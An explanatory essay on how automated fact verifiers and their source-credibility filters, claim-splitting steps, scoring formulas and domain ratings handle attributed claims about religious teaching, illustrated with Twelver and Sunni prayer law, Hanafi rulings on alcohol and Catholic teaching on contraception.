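# Source-credibility filters and religious authorities in automated fact verification

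## How an automated verifier reaches a verdict, and where source filters act

An automated fact verifier is a program that checks the statements in a text against evidence it retrieves, usually from the web. The text often comes from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models write fluently but sometimes make false statements. People can check the text too, but this is slow and costly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $4 for a single long answer. Researchers have therefore given the work to other language models, which split the text into claims, look for evidence on each claim and label it. Developers use the results to compare systems and, increasingly, to train them.

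Because anyone can publish on the web, a verifier may also include a source filter, meaning any rule that excludes, ranks or weights evidence by where it appeared. A filter can be a list of permitted sites, or it can use domain ratings, which give a whole website one credibility score regardless of the claim being checked. This simplification is reasonable for checking last month's inflation rate but works badly for claims about religion. Scripture, seminary sites, denominational presses and fatwa services (on which Muslim jurists answer questions of religious law) often score low or have no rating, yet they can be the best evidence of what a tradition teaches. A verifier can use documents to check whether Sunni jurists teach that God requires five prayers a day, even though no web search can settle whether God does require them.

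In an analysis published on 8 October 2026, OpenAI counted more than 70 million religion-related requests to ChatGPT a week over the year to September 2026. According to RELEVANT's *ChatGPT Gets More Than 70 Million Religion Questions a Week*, about 22 million of these concern the study of religious texts, 16 million concern practices, holidays and observance, and another 16 million concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Islam accounts for roughly 45% of the total, or more than 30 million requests a week, Christianity for 34%, and Hinduism, Judaism and Buddhism together for 7%.

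Many of these people want to know what their own tradition holds. They ask for commentaries from within it and, according to an OpenAI statement in lifePR's *70 Millionen Anfragen mit Glaubensbezug pro Woche auf ChatGPT*, they ask how it bears on everyday questions. Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT's Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* quotes OpenAI as saying that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth". A verifier can check what a school of law permits without becoming one. The figures count requests to a chatbot, not answers that passed through a verifier, so they measure demand for statements about doctrine but not the reach of any filter.

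### An example claim

One example is the sentence "Twelver Shi'i law lets the noon and afternoon prayers be combined without travel or need." Twelver Shi'ism is the largest branch of Shi'i Islam. Observant Muslims perform five daily prayers, each in its own period of the day, and combining two means performing one straight after the other within a single period. Twelver jurists hold that the noon and afternoon prayers share most of the time between midday and sunset, so they permit anyone to combine them on any day, though they commonly regard praying them separately as better.

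Sunni law, which the large majority of Muslims follow, is stricter and less uniform. The Hanafi school allows combining prayers only during the pilgrimage to Mecca. The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools also allow it for travellers and, under conditions that vary by school, in cases such as rain or illness. A Sunni jurist will ordinarily advise a healthy person who is at home and has no particular difficulty not to combine prayers routinely.

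The example is an attributed claim, meaning that it reports what a body of law holds. Without the attribution, it becomes a bare claim, "a Muslim may combine the noon and afternoon prayers without travel or need", on which the schools disagree. A Sunni ruling is evidence of how Sunnis regard the bare claim, but it has no bearing on what Twelver law permits. A verifier that treats the ruling as refuting the attributed claim is checking the wrong claim, however reputable the Sunni source.

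### From text to label

DREAM (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers at Amazon Web Services and Georgia Tech, is a working example of the whole procedure. It grades the output of "deep research agents", programs that search the web and write long reports. Its factuality check ignores the report's own citations and searches for new evidence, because a report can cite a source faithfully and still be wrong if the source is wrong or out of date.

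A language model begins by extracting the 30 factual claims that matter most to the user's question. In a report on how Muslims schedule their prayers, a single sentence about Twelver practice may not be among the 30, in which case it doesn't affect the score. If it is included, the extractor has to preserve its context. For example, the report may say "the two prayers may follow one another without travel or need" under the heading "Twelver law". Unless the extractor includes the heading in the claim, the attribution to Twelver law is lost before any search begins. DREAM's extractor already uses context in this way for dates, so that a phrase like "current status" keeps its meaning, and it should take the same care with schools of law.

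Next, a model writes several search queries for each claim. DREAM words them neutrally, so a claim that inflation dropped to 2% becomes the query "current inflation rate". This is meant to avoid confirmation bias, since searching for the exact assertion tends to turn up pages that repeat it. For the prayer claim, a good neutral query would be "Twelver Shi'i rules on combining noon and afternoon prayers", which doesn't presuppose an answer. A query made too neutral, such as "rules on combining prayers in Islam", would omit the school and return mostly Sunni pages, because there are more of them.

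A web search tool runs the queries, and the system removes duplicates and pools the rest. For the prayer claim, the pool might include the website of a Shi'i jurist's office with the full ruling, several Sunni fatwa services, an encyclopaedia article on Islamic prayer and a newspaper's guide to Ramadan.

A language model then goes through the pool twice, once to extract passages that explicitly confirm the claim and once to extract passages that refute it. It should take the ruling on the jurist's website as support. From the Sunni services, it may take a sentence such as "combining without an excuse is not permitted", which appears to refute the claim but describes Sunni law rather than the jurist's.

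Finally, a judging model reads the claim beside both sets of passages and chooses one of four labels. "Supported" means that the evidence explicitly confirms the claim, and "contradicted" means that it clearly refutes it. "Partially supported" means that the evidence is mixed or confirms only part of the claim. An encyclopaedia's remark that Shi'i Muslims often pray at three times of day instead of five would fit this label, because it describes the practice but omits the legal condition. DREAM uses "unverifiable" when evidence is missing, indirect or too weak, which other verifiers call "unsupported". The prayer claim should be labelled "supported" if the pool includes the jurist's page and the judging model distinguishes between the schools.

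### Four places for a source filter

Ben Avraham and colleagues describe no credibility filter in this sequence. Search results go straight from deduplication to evidence extraction. But the search engine has already selected and ranked the pages by its own criteria, and the researchers list retrieval bias among DREAM's limitations. A developer who wants more direct control over the quality of evidence can intervene at several points.

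In the bluntest method, the developer restricts the search tool to a list of approved sites or blocks it from using certain sites. If the approved list omits the jurist's office, the search can't retrieve the office's page. The judging model then has no Twelver source for a claim about Twelver law, and it correctly labels the evidence insufficient. The label is the same whether the list left out a real ruling's source or the writing model invented the ruling.

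Reranking keeps every page in the pool but orders the pages by a mixture of relevance and domain rating. Suppose the jurist's page has a relevance of 0.9 and a rating of 0.3, while a newspaper's guide to Muslim prayer has a relevance of 0.5 and a rating of 0.8. If the system multiplies the two numbers, the newspaper's guide ranks higher, with 0.40 against 0.27. The order matters because verifiers read only the top of the list to save compute. In one set-up tested in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), the verifier read four passages per claim, each of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is less than two printed pages in total. With that limit, the verifier would not read a ruling that reranking pushed into fifth place, just as if the ruling were on a blocklist.

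A developer can also leave the pool and its order unchanged and give the judging model each page's score. The model then sees the jurist's ruling with a note that its website rates three out of ten. The effect on the verdict is harder to predict. A good model might reason that a jurist's own office is the right place to look for that jurist's ruling, whatever the score. A more literal model might treat the low score as a sign of weak evidence and choose DREAM's "unverifiable" label, which includes evidence that is "too weak". The advantage of this design over the search limit and the reranker is that the ruling stays on record next to the label, so a person who audits the verdict can see what the model discounted.

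A source filter can act for the last time after the verdict, when the system grades the sources that the report cited. DREAM does this with a separate metric that rates the reputation of each cited website and leaves the factuality labels unchanged. Another metric checks whether each cited page supports the claim beside it. A report that cites the jurist's office for the prayer ruling could therefore pass on both factuality and citation support but still lose marks for the website's reputation. As a result, an agent that developers tune for high marks does better by citing a newspaper's paraphrase than by citing the ruling itself.

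Of these outcomes, "unsupported" is the least misleading error. The verdict can be worse if the surviving pages present the majority rule as if it applied to all Muslims. General guides to Islam often state that Muslims may combine prayers when travelling or in hardship, without specifying whose law this is. DREAM's search for opposing passages will find that sentence. If the judging model does not identify the rule as Sunni, it will mark a true statement about Twelver law as contradicted.

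DREAM's own validation tests whether the procedure notices false claims. Ben Avraham and colleagues paired 15 correct claims with plausible false versions, then replaced a growing share of the correct claims with the false ones. The factuality score fell in step with the rising error rate, while an older metric that only compared claims with their citations did not change. The experiment is small, but it is good evidence that the procedure notices false claims. It does not measure what happens to true claims when a filter removes their evidence.

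### How labels become a score

DREAM turns the labels for a report into one number:

F = (S + 0.5 × P) / (S + P + C)

S, P and C are the numbers of supported, partially supported and contradicted claims. Unverifiable claims are in neither the numerator nor the denominator. A common alternative is factual precision, which divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims, so every claim without support lowers the text's score.

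The choice between the two matters a good deal for minority teachings. Suppose a text makes ten claims, all of them true. Seven concern widely documented matters and are labeled supported. The other three report minority rulings, like the one on combined prayers, and a filter has removed the evidence for them. If the verifier labels those three unsupported, plain precision is 7/10, or 0.7, as though three-tenths of the text were wrong. DREAM's formula drops the three and gives 7/7, or 1.0. If the surviving pages state the majority ruling and the judging model labels the three contradicted, plain precision is still 0.7, and DREAM's formula gives 7/(7 + 3), which is also 0.7. If the model instead labels them partially supported, DREAM's score for the same text is 8.5/10, or 0.85.

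Dropping the unsupported claims is the fairer rule for a text whose sources the filter has excluded, but the score then no longer shows how much the verifier managed to check. A report with seven supported claims out of ten scores 1.0 once the other three are dropped, the same as a report with thirty out of thirty. In DREAM's comparison of open-source research agents, the best on factuality scored 58.15 out of 100 and the weakest 44.64, but readers can't tell from those scores alone how many claims were dropped from each calculation. If the filter excluded every source for a report on the law of a small community, the report would have no score, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. Under plain precision it would score zero, the same as a fabrication. A verifier could avoid both problems with almost no extra work by publishing the share of claims it could not check next to the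 score.

DREAM does not apply the lenient rule everywhere. When it checks a report's citations, a page that neither supports nor refutes the claim it is cited for stays in the denominator and lowers the result. That is reasonable, since the writer is at fault for citing an irrelevant page but not for the absence of their best source from the verifier's pool.

### Factuality scores as training rewards

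A score that is used only to rank finished reports does limited harm when it is wrong, but developers also use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model writes several answers to the same question, each answer is scored, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored above average. Verifiers used to be too slow for this. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, report that VeriScore, a widely used verifier that searches Google for evidence, took about two minutes per answer. Their faster version takes under five seconds, which is fast enough to use during training.

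The reward has three parts. The main part is F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The 1 prevents division by zero. An optional second part, log(1 + F), favours answers with more supported claims. The third part adds a bonus if a judging model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, to discourage answers that are accurate but irrelevant.

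For the ten-claim text, the main part of the reward is 7/11, or 0.64, when the three minority rulings are included and there is no evidence for them. Without the rulings, it is 7/8, or 0.88. If the model writes two answers of each kind, the average is 0.76, so the complete answers fall 0.12 below it and the shortened ones rise 0.12 above. Training then makes the shortened kind more likely. The bonus for detail does not offset this, because it counts only supported claims, and both versions have seven. The bonus for a preferred answer is 0.1 in the group's main model. Even if cutting the rulings turned a win into a loss in that comparison, the answer would lose 0.1 and gain 0.24.

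The experiments show the same pressure more generally. When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision alone, unsupported claims fell from an average of 22.1 per answer to 10.1, while supported ones rose from 23.5 to 30.0. By this measure the trained model was far more reliable, and much of what disappeared was surely invention, as intended. But the count of unsupported claims also includes true statements whose evidence never reached the verifier. The researchers also found that models sometimes gave safe generalities instead of specific answers. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details were not readily available, and then gave correct facts about immigration law. An answer about religion could similarly cover the five daily prayers at length, because they are easy to confirm, and omit where the schools disagree.

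Chen, Asai and colleagues, by contrast, designed a reward that does not penalize missing evidence. It gives an answer 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved pages, and 0 if it finds any. An answer can therefore include the three rulings without support and still receive 1, but a single "contradiction" reduces the reward to 0, even though no one disputes the other seven claims.

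| What the answer does with the three rulings | Precision part of the Meta reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Includes them; verifier finds support | 10/11 = 0.91 | 1 |
| Includes them; verifier finds no evidence | 7/11 = 0.64 | 1 |
| Includes them; verifier sees a contradiction | 7/11 = 0.64 | 0 |
| Omits them | 7/8 = 0.88 | 1 |

The binary reward is therefore the safer of the two rewards for minority teachings if the judging model distinguishes between the schools, but the more dangerous one if it does not. Its evidence comes from what the researchers call "reliable documents", which are up to ten web pages per question that they fetched through Google before training. They discarded any question with fewer than three pages. A strict source filter at that stage would weaken the evidence on a small tradition and could remove questions about it from training altogether.

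On a test that asks for biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen, Asai and colleagues interpret this as selective removal of errors, which is very likely right for biographies by a small model. However, the test counts a claim as correct only if the retrieved passages support it, so dropping three true but unsupported claims would be recorded as three fewer errors. Neither group reports separate results for religious questions, so the loss of minority rulings is predicted from the form of the rewards and has not been observed. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both methods as baselines for its own approach.

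Training can discourage omissions by rewarding coverage. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses no live retrieval during training and compares each answer with a checklist of previously verified facts that were already within the original model's knowledge. An answer loses reward if it leaves out a listed fact. This protects only the facts on the list, so if a source filter kept the ruling on combined prayers from passing the earlier verification, a model could still omit it without losing reward.

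## What it means to say that a tradition holds something

A verifier could check the claim "Muslims hold that drinking wine is forbidden" against the Qur'an, a fatwa, a manual of law or an opinion poll, and the four may not agree. The claim about combined prayers was easier to check because it named a body of law. Most sentences about religion are less specific. Their subject may be an institution, a group of scholars or a whole population, and verbs such as "hold" and "believe" apply equally well to all three.

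The table separates seven kinds of claim. Apart from the flood, the examples all concern alcohol in Islam.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would establish it | What is beside the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the world | A flood once covered the whole earth | Geological evidence | How many people believe it |
| Bare ruling | Drinking wine is forbidden | A moral or religious argument; no document settles it | Polls, and the number of pages that repeat it |
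| What a text says | The Qur'an tells believers to avoid wine | The passage, in a sound edition and translation | Whether Muslims obey it |
| What an official body teaches | Egypt's state fatwa office teaches that beer is forbidden | The office's own ruling, if still in force | What Egyptians think of the ruling |
| What most recognised scholars of a school conclude | Most Hanafi jurists today forbid beer in any amount | The school's standard manuals and its jurists' recent rulings | Rulings from other schools |
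| What most adherents believe | Most Muslims in Indonesia think drinking is wrong | A representative survey of opinion | Scripture and fatwas |
| What adherents do | Most Muslims in Indonesia do not drink | Surveys of behaviour, health and sales data | What people say is right |

Scripture is sometimes relevant to a claim about the world. Historians use the Hebrew Bible as one source on the kings of ancient Judah and weigh it as they would any other old text. But the flood story in Genesis proves only what Genesis contains, and whether water once covered the whole earth is a question for geology.

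A bare ruling, such as "Drinking wine is forbidden", is the hardest kind of statement for a verifier because it is phrased like a fact. *VERISCORE* (2024) defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the modifiers needed to identify it. The ruling fits this definition poorly because it omits whose law forbids drinking wine. When splitting text, *TriQua* (2026) instructs the model to treat subjective judgements "without attribution" as opinions and not to extract them. Under either rule, a verifier should skip the bare ruling and keep "Hanafi jurists forbid drinking wine". However, the example of an opinion in *TriQua* is "This is the best approach", where "best" signals a judgement more obviously than "forbidden" does. "Parking here is forbidden" is an ordinary factual claim, because everyone knows which authority controls the street. A model could easily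 read the religious ruling in the same way, and the verdict would then depend on whose pages the search happened to return.

The difference between a text and its interpreters matters just as much. The Qur'an tells believers to avoid *khamr*, usually translated as "wine", and early jurists disagreed over which drinks the word covered. Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, forbade grape wine in any amount but allowed some other drinks, such as those made from honey or grain, in quantities too small to intoxicate. Later Hanafi jurists mostly followed the stricter view of his student al-Shaybani, who forbade every intoxicating drink in any amount. A quotation from Abu Hanifa is therefore good evidence of what he taught but poor evidence of what the school's jurists now conclude, and the verse alone is not enough to establish either.

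Belief and practice also differ, since people often do things they consider wrong. Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in 25 countries whether behaviours such as drinking alcohol, gambling and having affairs are morally wrong. The answers are evidence of moral opinion in those countries, but not of how many people drink.

### Catholic teaching on contraception

Catholic teaching on contraception is a good test case because both the doctrine and the dissent from it are on record. In the encyclical *Humanae Vitae*, a formal papal letter to the bishops and all Catholics, Paul VI (1968) ruled out any action before, during or after sex that is "specifically intended to prevent procreation". He called deliberately contraceptive sex "intrinsically wrong" and rejected the argument that it could be a lesser evil.

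Short summaries of the teaching often omit its limits. Paul VI allowed couples with good reasons for spacing births to have sex only on infertile days. He also allowed medical treatment that causes infertility, provided that infertility is not its purpose. The claim "the Catholic Church forbids family planning" is therefore false, but "the Catholic Church teaches that deliberately contraceptive sex is wrong" is true. Paul VI's letter dates from 1968, and Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025) describes the same objection to condoms, hormonal pills and sterilisation as current teaching.

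*What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports the most recent Pew figures on what Catholics themselves believe about contraception, from a March 2025 survey of 3,605 US adults. Among Catholics, 13% said that using contraceptives is morally wrong, 41% said that it is morally acceptable and 45% said that it is not a moral issue. About 1% did not answer. Eleven percent of white Catholics and 15% of Hispanic Catholics said that it is wrong, compared with 8% of all US adults. Sampling error could not plausibly account for the gap between 13% of Catholics and a majority.

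"Catholics hold that contraception is wrong" is true as a statement of the Church's teaching but false as a statement of what most American Catholics believe. Other wordings of the sentence get different labels.

| What the sentence is taken to mean | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Catholic Church teaches that deliberately contraceptive sex is wrong | *Humanae Vitae* | Supported |
| Most US Catholics believe that using contraceptives is morally wrong | 13% say so | Contradicted |
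| Most US Catholics want the Church to keep its rule | 84% say it should allow birth control | Contradicted |
| Most Catholics in the world believe that contraception is morally wrong | National surveys covering only some countries | Unsupported |

The 84% comes from Pew's survey of 1,787 Catholics in February 2025. Pew asked what the Church should allow rather than what is right or wrong. The wording is also less exact than in the later survey, because "birth control" can include the natural methods that the Church permits. Pew's figures by Mass attendance help show whether the result depends on including self-described Catholics who rarely go to church. Counting only regular churchgoers narrows the gap between doctrine and opinion but does not close it, since 72% of those who attend Mass at least weekly said that the Church should allow birth control, compared with 90% of the rest.

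The worldwide claim is harder to settle. Catholic News Agency (2024) reported that most Catholics in the United States and six Latin American countries wanted the Church to allow birth control, including 86% in Argentina. According to The Tablet's *Moral attitudes vary starkly between Christians across the world, survey reveals* (2026), fewer than 14% of Christians in each European country that Pew surveyed considered contraception morally unacceptable, while Catholic teachings on abortion, contraception and divorce had much wider acceptance in other parts of the world. The European figure counts all Christians, so a verifier should not apply it to Catholics alone. Majorities in these seven countries or in Europe also don't establish what most Catholics worldwide believe.

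Expert opinion can also differ from a tradition's official teaching. In 1963 Pope John XXIII set up a commission on birth control, which Paul VI enlarged. Its majority report recommended changing the teaching, according to Catholic Treasury Network's *Of Human Life*. Paul VI declined to follow it. He wrote in the encyclical that the commission had not fully agreed and that some of the proposed criteria conflicted with what the Church had constantly taught. "Most of the pope's commission favoured change" and "the Church teaches that contraception is wrong" are therefore both true. A verifier that took the majority report as the Church's position would report the opposite of the teaching, even though its source was a papal commission.

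None of this evidence bears on whether contraception is wrong. When a Gallup poll in May 2026 showed falling acceptance of birth control among Americans, Catholic World Report's *Gallup poll* (2026) quoted the Catholic ethicist Joseph Meaney as saying "what is right is not necessarily popular". A critic of the teaching could reply that an encyclical does not establish what is right either.

### Can a church believe what most of its members reject?

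On the simplest philosophical account of group belief, called summative, a group believes something if most of its members do. *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, describes summative views more generally as those that explain a group's beliefs entirely by adding up the states of its members. In the US, 13% of Catholics call contraception wrong, so the simple account implies that American Catholics, as a group, do not believe that it is. The account is easy to apply because a survey can settle the question, but it is a bad guide to doctrine. If doctrine were simply majority opinion, a Catholic who disagreed with the Church on contraception would be mistaken about what the Church taught, and the change that 84% of American Catholics are asking for would already have happened.

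Many philosophers reject the summative account for more general reasons. Lackey reports in *Group Belief* a widespread view that a group can believe something its members do not, and vice versa. Margaret Gilbert, who did much to establish this view, imagined a college whose food committee and library committee have the same members, all of whom think the college meals contain too much starch. The food committee may well hold this opinion while the library committee has no opinion on starch. Adding up individual beliefs can't explain the difference, because the individuals are the same.

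The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know* gives the example of a jury that disagrees with every one of its members. Each juror has heard hearsay that points to guilt and privately believes the defendant is guilty. The rules of evidence exclude the hearsay, and without it the jury as a body has good grounds to believe the defendant is innocent. The example concerns justified belief, and one could reply that the jury returns a verdict without believing it. It still shows why a group's official conclusion can follow rules that do not bind its members in private.

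In Gilbert's account, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Each member openly expresses readiness to take part, and everyone knows that the others have done so. Members don't have to be privately convinced. But because the commitment is joint, no one can cancel it alone, and a member who speaks against the group's view without adding something like "personally" gives the others grounds to complain. A Catholic school teacher who told a class that the Church has no objection to the pill would draw this kind of complaint. The teacher could say, "The Church objects to the pill, but personally I disagree," without misreporting the group's view.

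Gilbert's account has more trouble with the silent majority of a tradition's members. Most American Catholics, for example, have never expressed readiness to join in believing that contraception is wrong, and many have told pollsters that it isn't. Gilbert can answer that members may instead be jointly committed to letting certain people decide what the Church believes. The pope's decision then counts as the Church's belief even if most members think it mistaken. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela amended the account along similar lines, so that only "operative members", who have the standing to decide for the group, need to accept the view. Each tradition's own rules determine who has that standing. On either version, the Catholic Church believes that contraception is wrong. But this conclusion depends on a commitment to the authority of popes and bishops, and it is doubtful that every baptised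 person who identifies as Catholic has made one.

Lackey's main objection is that joint acceptance is too easy a test for group belief. In her example, published on Oxford University Press's blog, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. For financial reasons, they jointly adopt and advertise the official position that it is neither highly addictive nor harmful. By the joint acceptance account, the company believes its advertisements, but intuitively it is lying. Lackey makes a similar point about groups that adopt a position without caring whether it is true, which she calls "bullshit" in the philosophical sense.

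Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, replies that joint acceptance accounts can handle her cases. Another possible defence is to count a joint commitment as belief only if the group is aiming at the truth. That would exclude the tobacco company, but it would also make group belief much rarer than everyday talk suggests.

Lackey's own theory, the Group Agent Account, again explains group belief through the beliefs of individuals, though not of every member. A group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their combined reasons are not substantially incoherent. The second condition excludes cases where members reach the same conclusion on conflicting grounds.

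Suppose a church has 1,000 bishops who settle its doctrine and 10 million lay members, 86% of whom reject a teaching. If 900 of the bishops sincerely accept the teaching on compatible grounds, the summative account implies that the church does not believe it, while Gilbert's extended account and Lackey's account both imply that it does. If the same 900 instead privately reject the teaching but keep teaching it to avoid admitting a past error, the summative account still implies that the church does not believe it, and Gilbert's still implies that it does, unless she adds a sincerity requirement. Lackey's account now implies that the church does not believe the teaching, because too few of the bishops do.

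In both cases, however, the church does *teach* it. Likewise, the tobacco company's official position was that smoking is not highly addictive, whether or not anyone on the board believed it. An official position is a public act, which documents can establish. Documents are far weaker evidence of what a thousand bishops privately think, so a verifier has no practical way to apply Lackey's test, nor does it need to. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), a blog post on Lackey's book, argues that talk of group belief has several legitimate senses, and the contraception case fits that conclusion well. The safest wording names the act or the population, as in "the Church teaches", "the school's jurists permit", or "most American Catholics say". Where a text only says that a tradition "believes" something, the verifier should decide which of these is meant before searching, or label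 the readings separately.

### How claim splitting loses the attribution

Careful attribution doesn't help if the verifier drops it when splitting the text into claims. For example, the shortest claim in "Hanafi jurists hold that beer is forbidden" is "beer is forbidden", which leaves out the jurists.

Researchers met this problem long before chatbots, in work on open information extraction, which turns sentences into short subject–relation–object statements. Given a sentence saying that early scientists believed the earth is the centre of the universe, a simple extractor would extract only that the earth is the centre of the universe. *A Survey on Open Information Extraction* (2018) calls this inappropriate, since the sentence asserts only that people believed it. OLLIE, an early system, addressed this by adding a field for who held the belief.

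Benchmark designers disagreed on how to treat attributed claims. For a sentence in which conspiracy theorists say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, the guidelines of *BenchIE* (2021) describe the birth in Kenya as the "core information" and require annotators to record it as one fact and the attribution as another. *BenchIE^FL* (2024), a re-annotation of the same benchmark, reverses this. For a sentence reporting that the earth is flat "according to an Apple Valley man", it accepts the extraction that includes the attribution and rejects the plain statement that the earth is flat.

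Both habits persist in current work. The annotators for *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) removed what the paper calls "meta-talk", such as "The video shows", before checking each fact. This does no harm when they then check the fact against the same video. But if a splitter removes "The Catechism states" before searching the open web, it has removed the subject of the claim. By contrast, the splitting instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) list "X says Y" as a relationship the model must identify and require quotations to stay connected to their speaker.

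Recording the attribution as a separate fact is not enough either, because some verifiers, such as the one in *CLATTER* (2025), count a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every component. Split in the *BenchIE* manner, "the Catholic Church teaches that contraception is wrong" becomes "the Church teaches this" and "contraception is wrong". *Humanae Vitae* supports the first component, but a search on the second is likely to find medical advice and the Pew figure of 8% of US adults. The verifier would then mark the whole sentence unsupported, even though it is true. A system that scores each component separately would give the sentence one out of two, or zero if the splitter kept only the second component.

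The most direct published evidence of attribution loss comes from *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), which compares a new splitting method with the instructions from FActScore, an older and widely used verifier. In one case, a sentence reported that people "said they thought" something, and the FActScore instructions produced a stronger statement of belief without the reporting frame. In another, a claim about what a Facebook post said became two claims with weaker reference to the post. Tran and colleagues instruct the model to keep the reporting verb and never to turn reported intentions into events. This preserved the reporting language in 95–97% of cases by one automatic measure and 98–99% by another.

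These are examples and a retention rate for one method, so they do not show how often other splitters lose attributions. The lower figures also come from a list of 27 verb forms, including "said", "announced", "alleged" and "warned", which suits news reports. The list does not include "teaches", "holds", "believes", "permits" or "forbids", the verbs used in most statements of doctrine. Tran and colleagues' method produced more accurate verdicts than the FActScore instructions on all five fact-checking datasets they tested, by 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points. But the two methods differ in several ways, so the whole gain should not be credited to attribution.

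*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives a more general test, which is that an extracted claim should be true whenever the source text is true. "Beer is forbidden" fails this test when extracted from "Hanafi jurists hold that beer is forbidden", because the jurists could hold it and be wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extraction methods. About 99% of claims passed for two of the methods, 96.6% for another and 89.1% for the other. The failures include every kind of distortion, so the share due to lost attribution is unknown.

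A claim can pass that test and still lose context that its verdict depends on. In the researchers' example, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations. The extract "John Smith supports government regulations" is faithful to the sentence, but the verifier may label it false if a search finds that he opposes regulation of health care. To measure how often lost context changes the verdict, the researchers wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. Across the four methods and two search engines, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. A developer could run the same comparison on the claim about combined prayers, with and without the words "Twelver law".

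Other evidence suggests that splitting errors are usually small. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a verifier for veterinary answers, reports a hand check of 120 text segments that found problems in 11, of which 5 were slight changes of meaning. Correcting the splits changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average. But veterinary answers mostly state facts directly, whereas in an answer about religious law, a sentence may be checkable only because of its attribution. A writer may also name the jurist only in the citation, and Ben Avraham and colleagues set citations aside when they check facts.

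A special rule for checking attributions can also introduce errors. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a verifier that looks for reporting words such as "said", "declared" and "according to". When it finds one, a second model call checks whether the evidence establishes the speaker, the statement and its time, and can change the verdict to "not enough information". Among 293 claims, the rule examined 15 and withheld 10 verdicts, 7 of which had been correct. In one case it mistook the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" for a reporting verb. The sample was small, and so was the model, at 9 billion parameters. But requiring a speaker and a time suits a politician's remark much better than the position of a school of law, which may rest on manuals written by many people over centuries. For "according to the Hanafi school",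 the check should determine whose teaching the passage reports and whether the school still follows it.

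## Credibility scores assigned to web domains

A verifier that keeps the words "according to the Hanafi school" still has to find a page that reports what Hanafi jurists teach, and a domain rating can determine whether it reads that page. Most ratings in use come from organisations that set out to judge news. They measure how a publisher behaves, such as whether it corrects its mistakes and names its owners. These measures are less useful for a jurist's office than for a site that covers elections, because the office is very unlikely to be wrong about what its own jurist has ruled.

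### NewsGuard

Journalists at the company NewsGuard score news and information websites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria, and a site earns either all the points for a criterion or none. If a criterion does not apply, the analyst enters "N/A" and the site keeps the points.

The table applies the criteria to an imaginary fatwa service. A committee of jurists answers questions and signs its answers collectively. The service is open about its religious mission, is funded by donors it does not name, carries no advertising and has never published a correction.

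| Criterion | Points | Likely result for the fatwa service |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Pass |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Pass |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 | Fail: no published corrections |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | N/A: open advocacy site |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Pass |
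| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Fail: unnamed donors |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | N/A: no advertising |
| Identifies who is in charge | 5 | Pass |
| Names its authors | 5 | Fail: answers signed by a committee |

The service scores 75, the lowest mark in the band NewsGuard calls "Generally Credible". It lost 25 points for the three failures, none of which concerns whether the committee issued the rulings on its site. The rule on corrections fits especially badly because analysts look for at least one published correction a year, but a jurist who reaches a different conclusion normally issues a new ruling.

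A religious site can lose far more points over scientific claims. It can fail NewsGuard's first criterion by stating as fact claims that abundant scientific evidence contradicts, if the analyst thinks this could mislead visitors on important topics. Failing the first criterion is also a listed ground for failing the second. If the same service also ran articles denying evolution, it could lose another 40 points and score 35, in the band labelled "Proceed with Maximum Caution". Its page on combining prayers would still be just as good evidence of what its jurists permit. The rulings themselves should not lower the score, since NewsGuard does not mark sites down for the opinions they express.

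Religious outlets can also score well. Choudhury (2021) reported in *Muslim news site scores higher than mainstream press in NewsGuard rating* that NewsGuard gave the British site 5Pillars 87.5 points, more than Al Jazeera or the Daily Mail. But 5Pillars publishes news, which is what the criteria were designed for.

### Media Bias/Fact Check

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is an American website that rates media outlets for political bias and accuracy. MBFC's *About This Data* counts 9,850 current sources in July 2026. Researchers rely heavily on the site. MBFC's *Methodology* cites a count of 372 scholarly papers that mention or use its ratings, 263 of them on misinformation.

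Its score for factual reporting runs from 0, the best, to 10:

score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

Reviewers score each component from 0 to 10. A total of 0 is rated Very High, followed by High (up to 1.9), Mostly Factual (up to 4.4), Mixed (up to 6.4), Low (up to 8.4) and Very Low.

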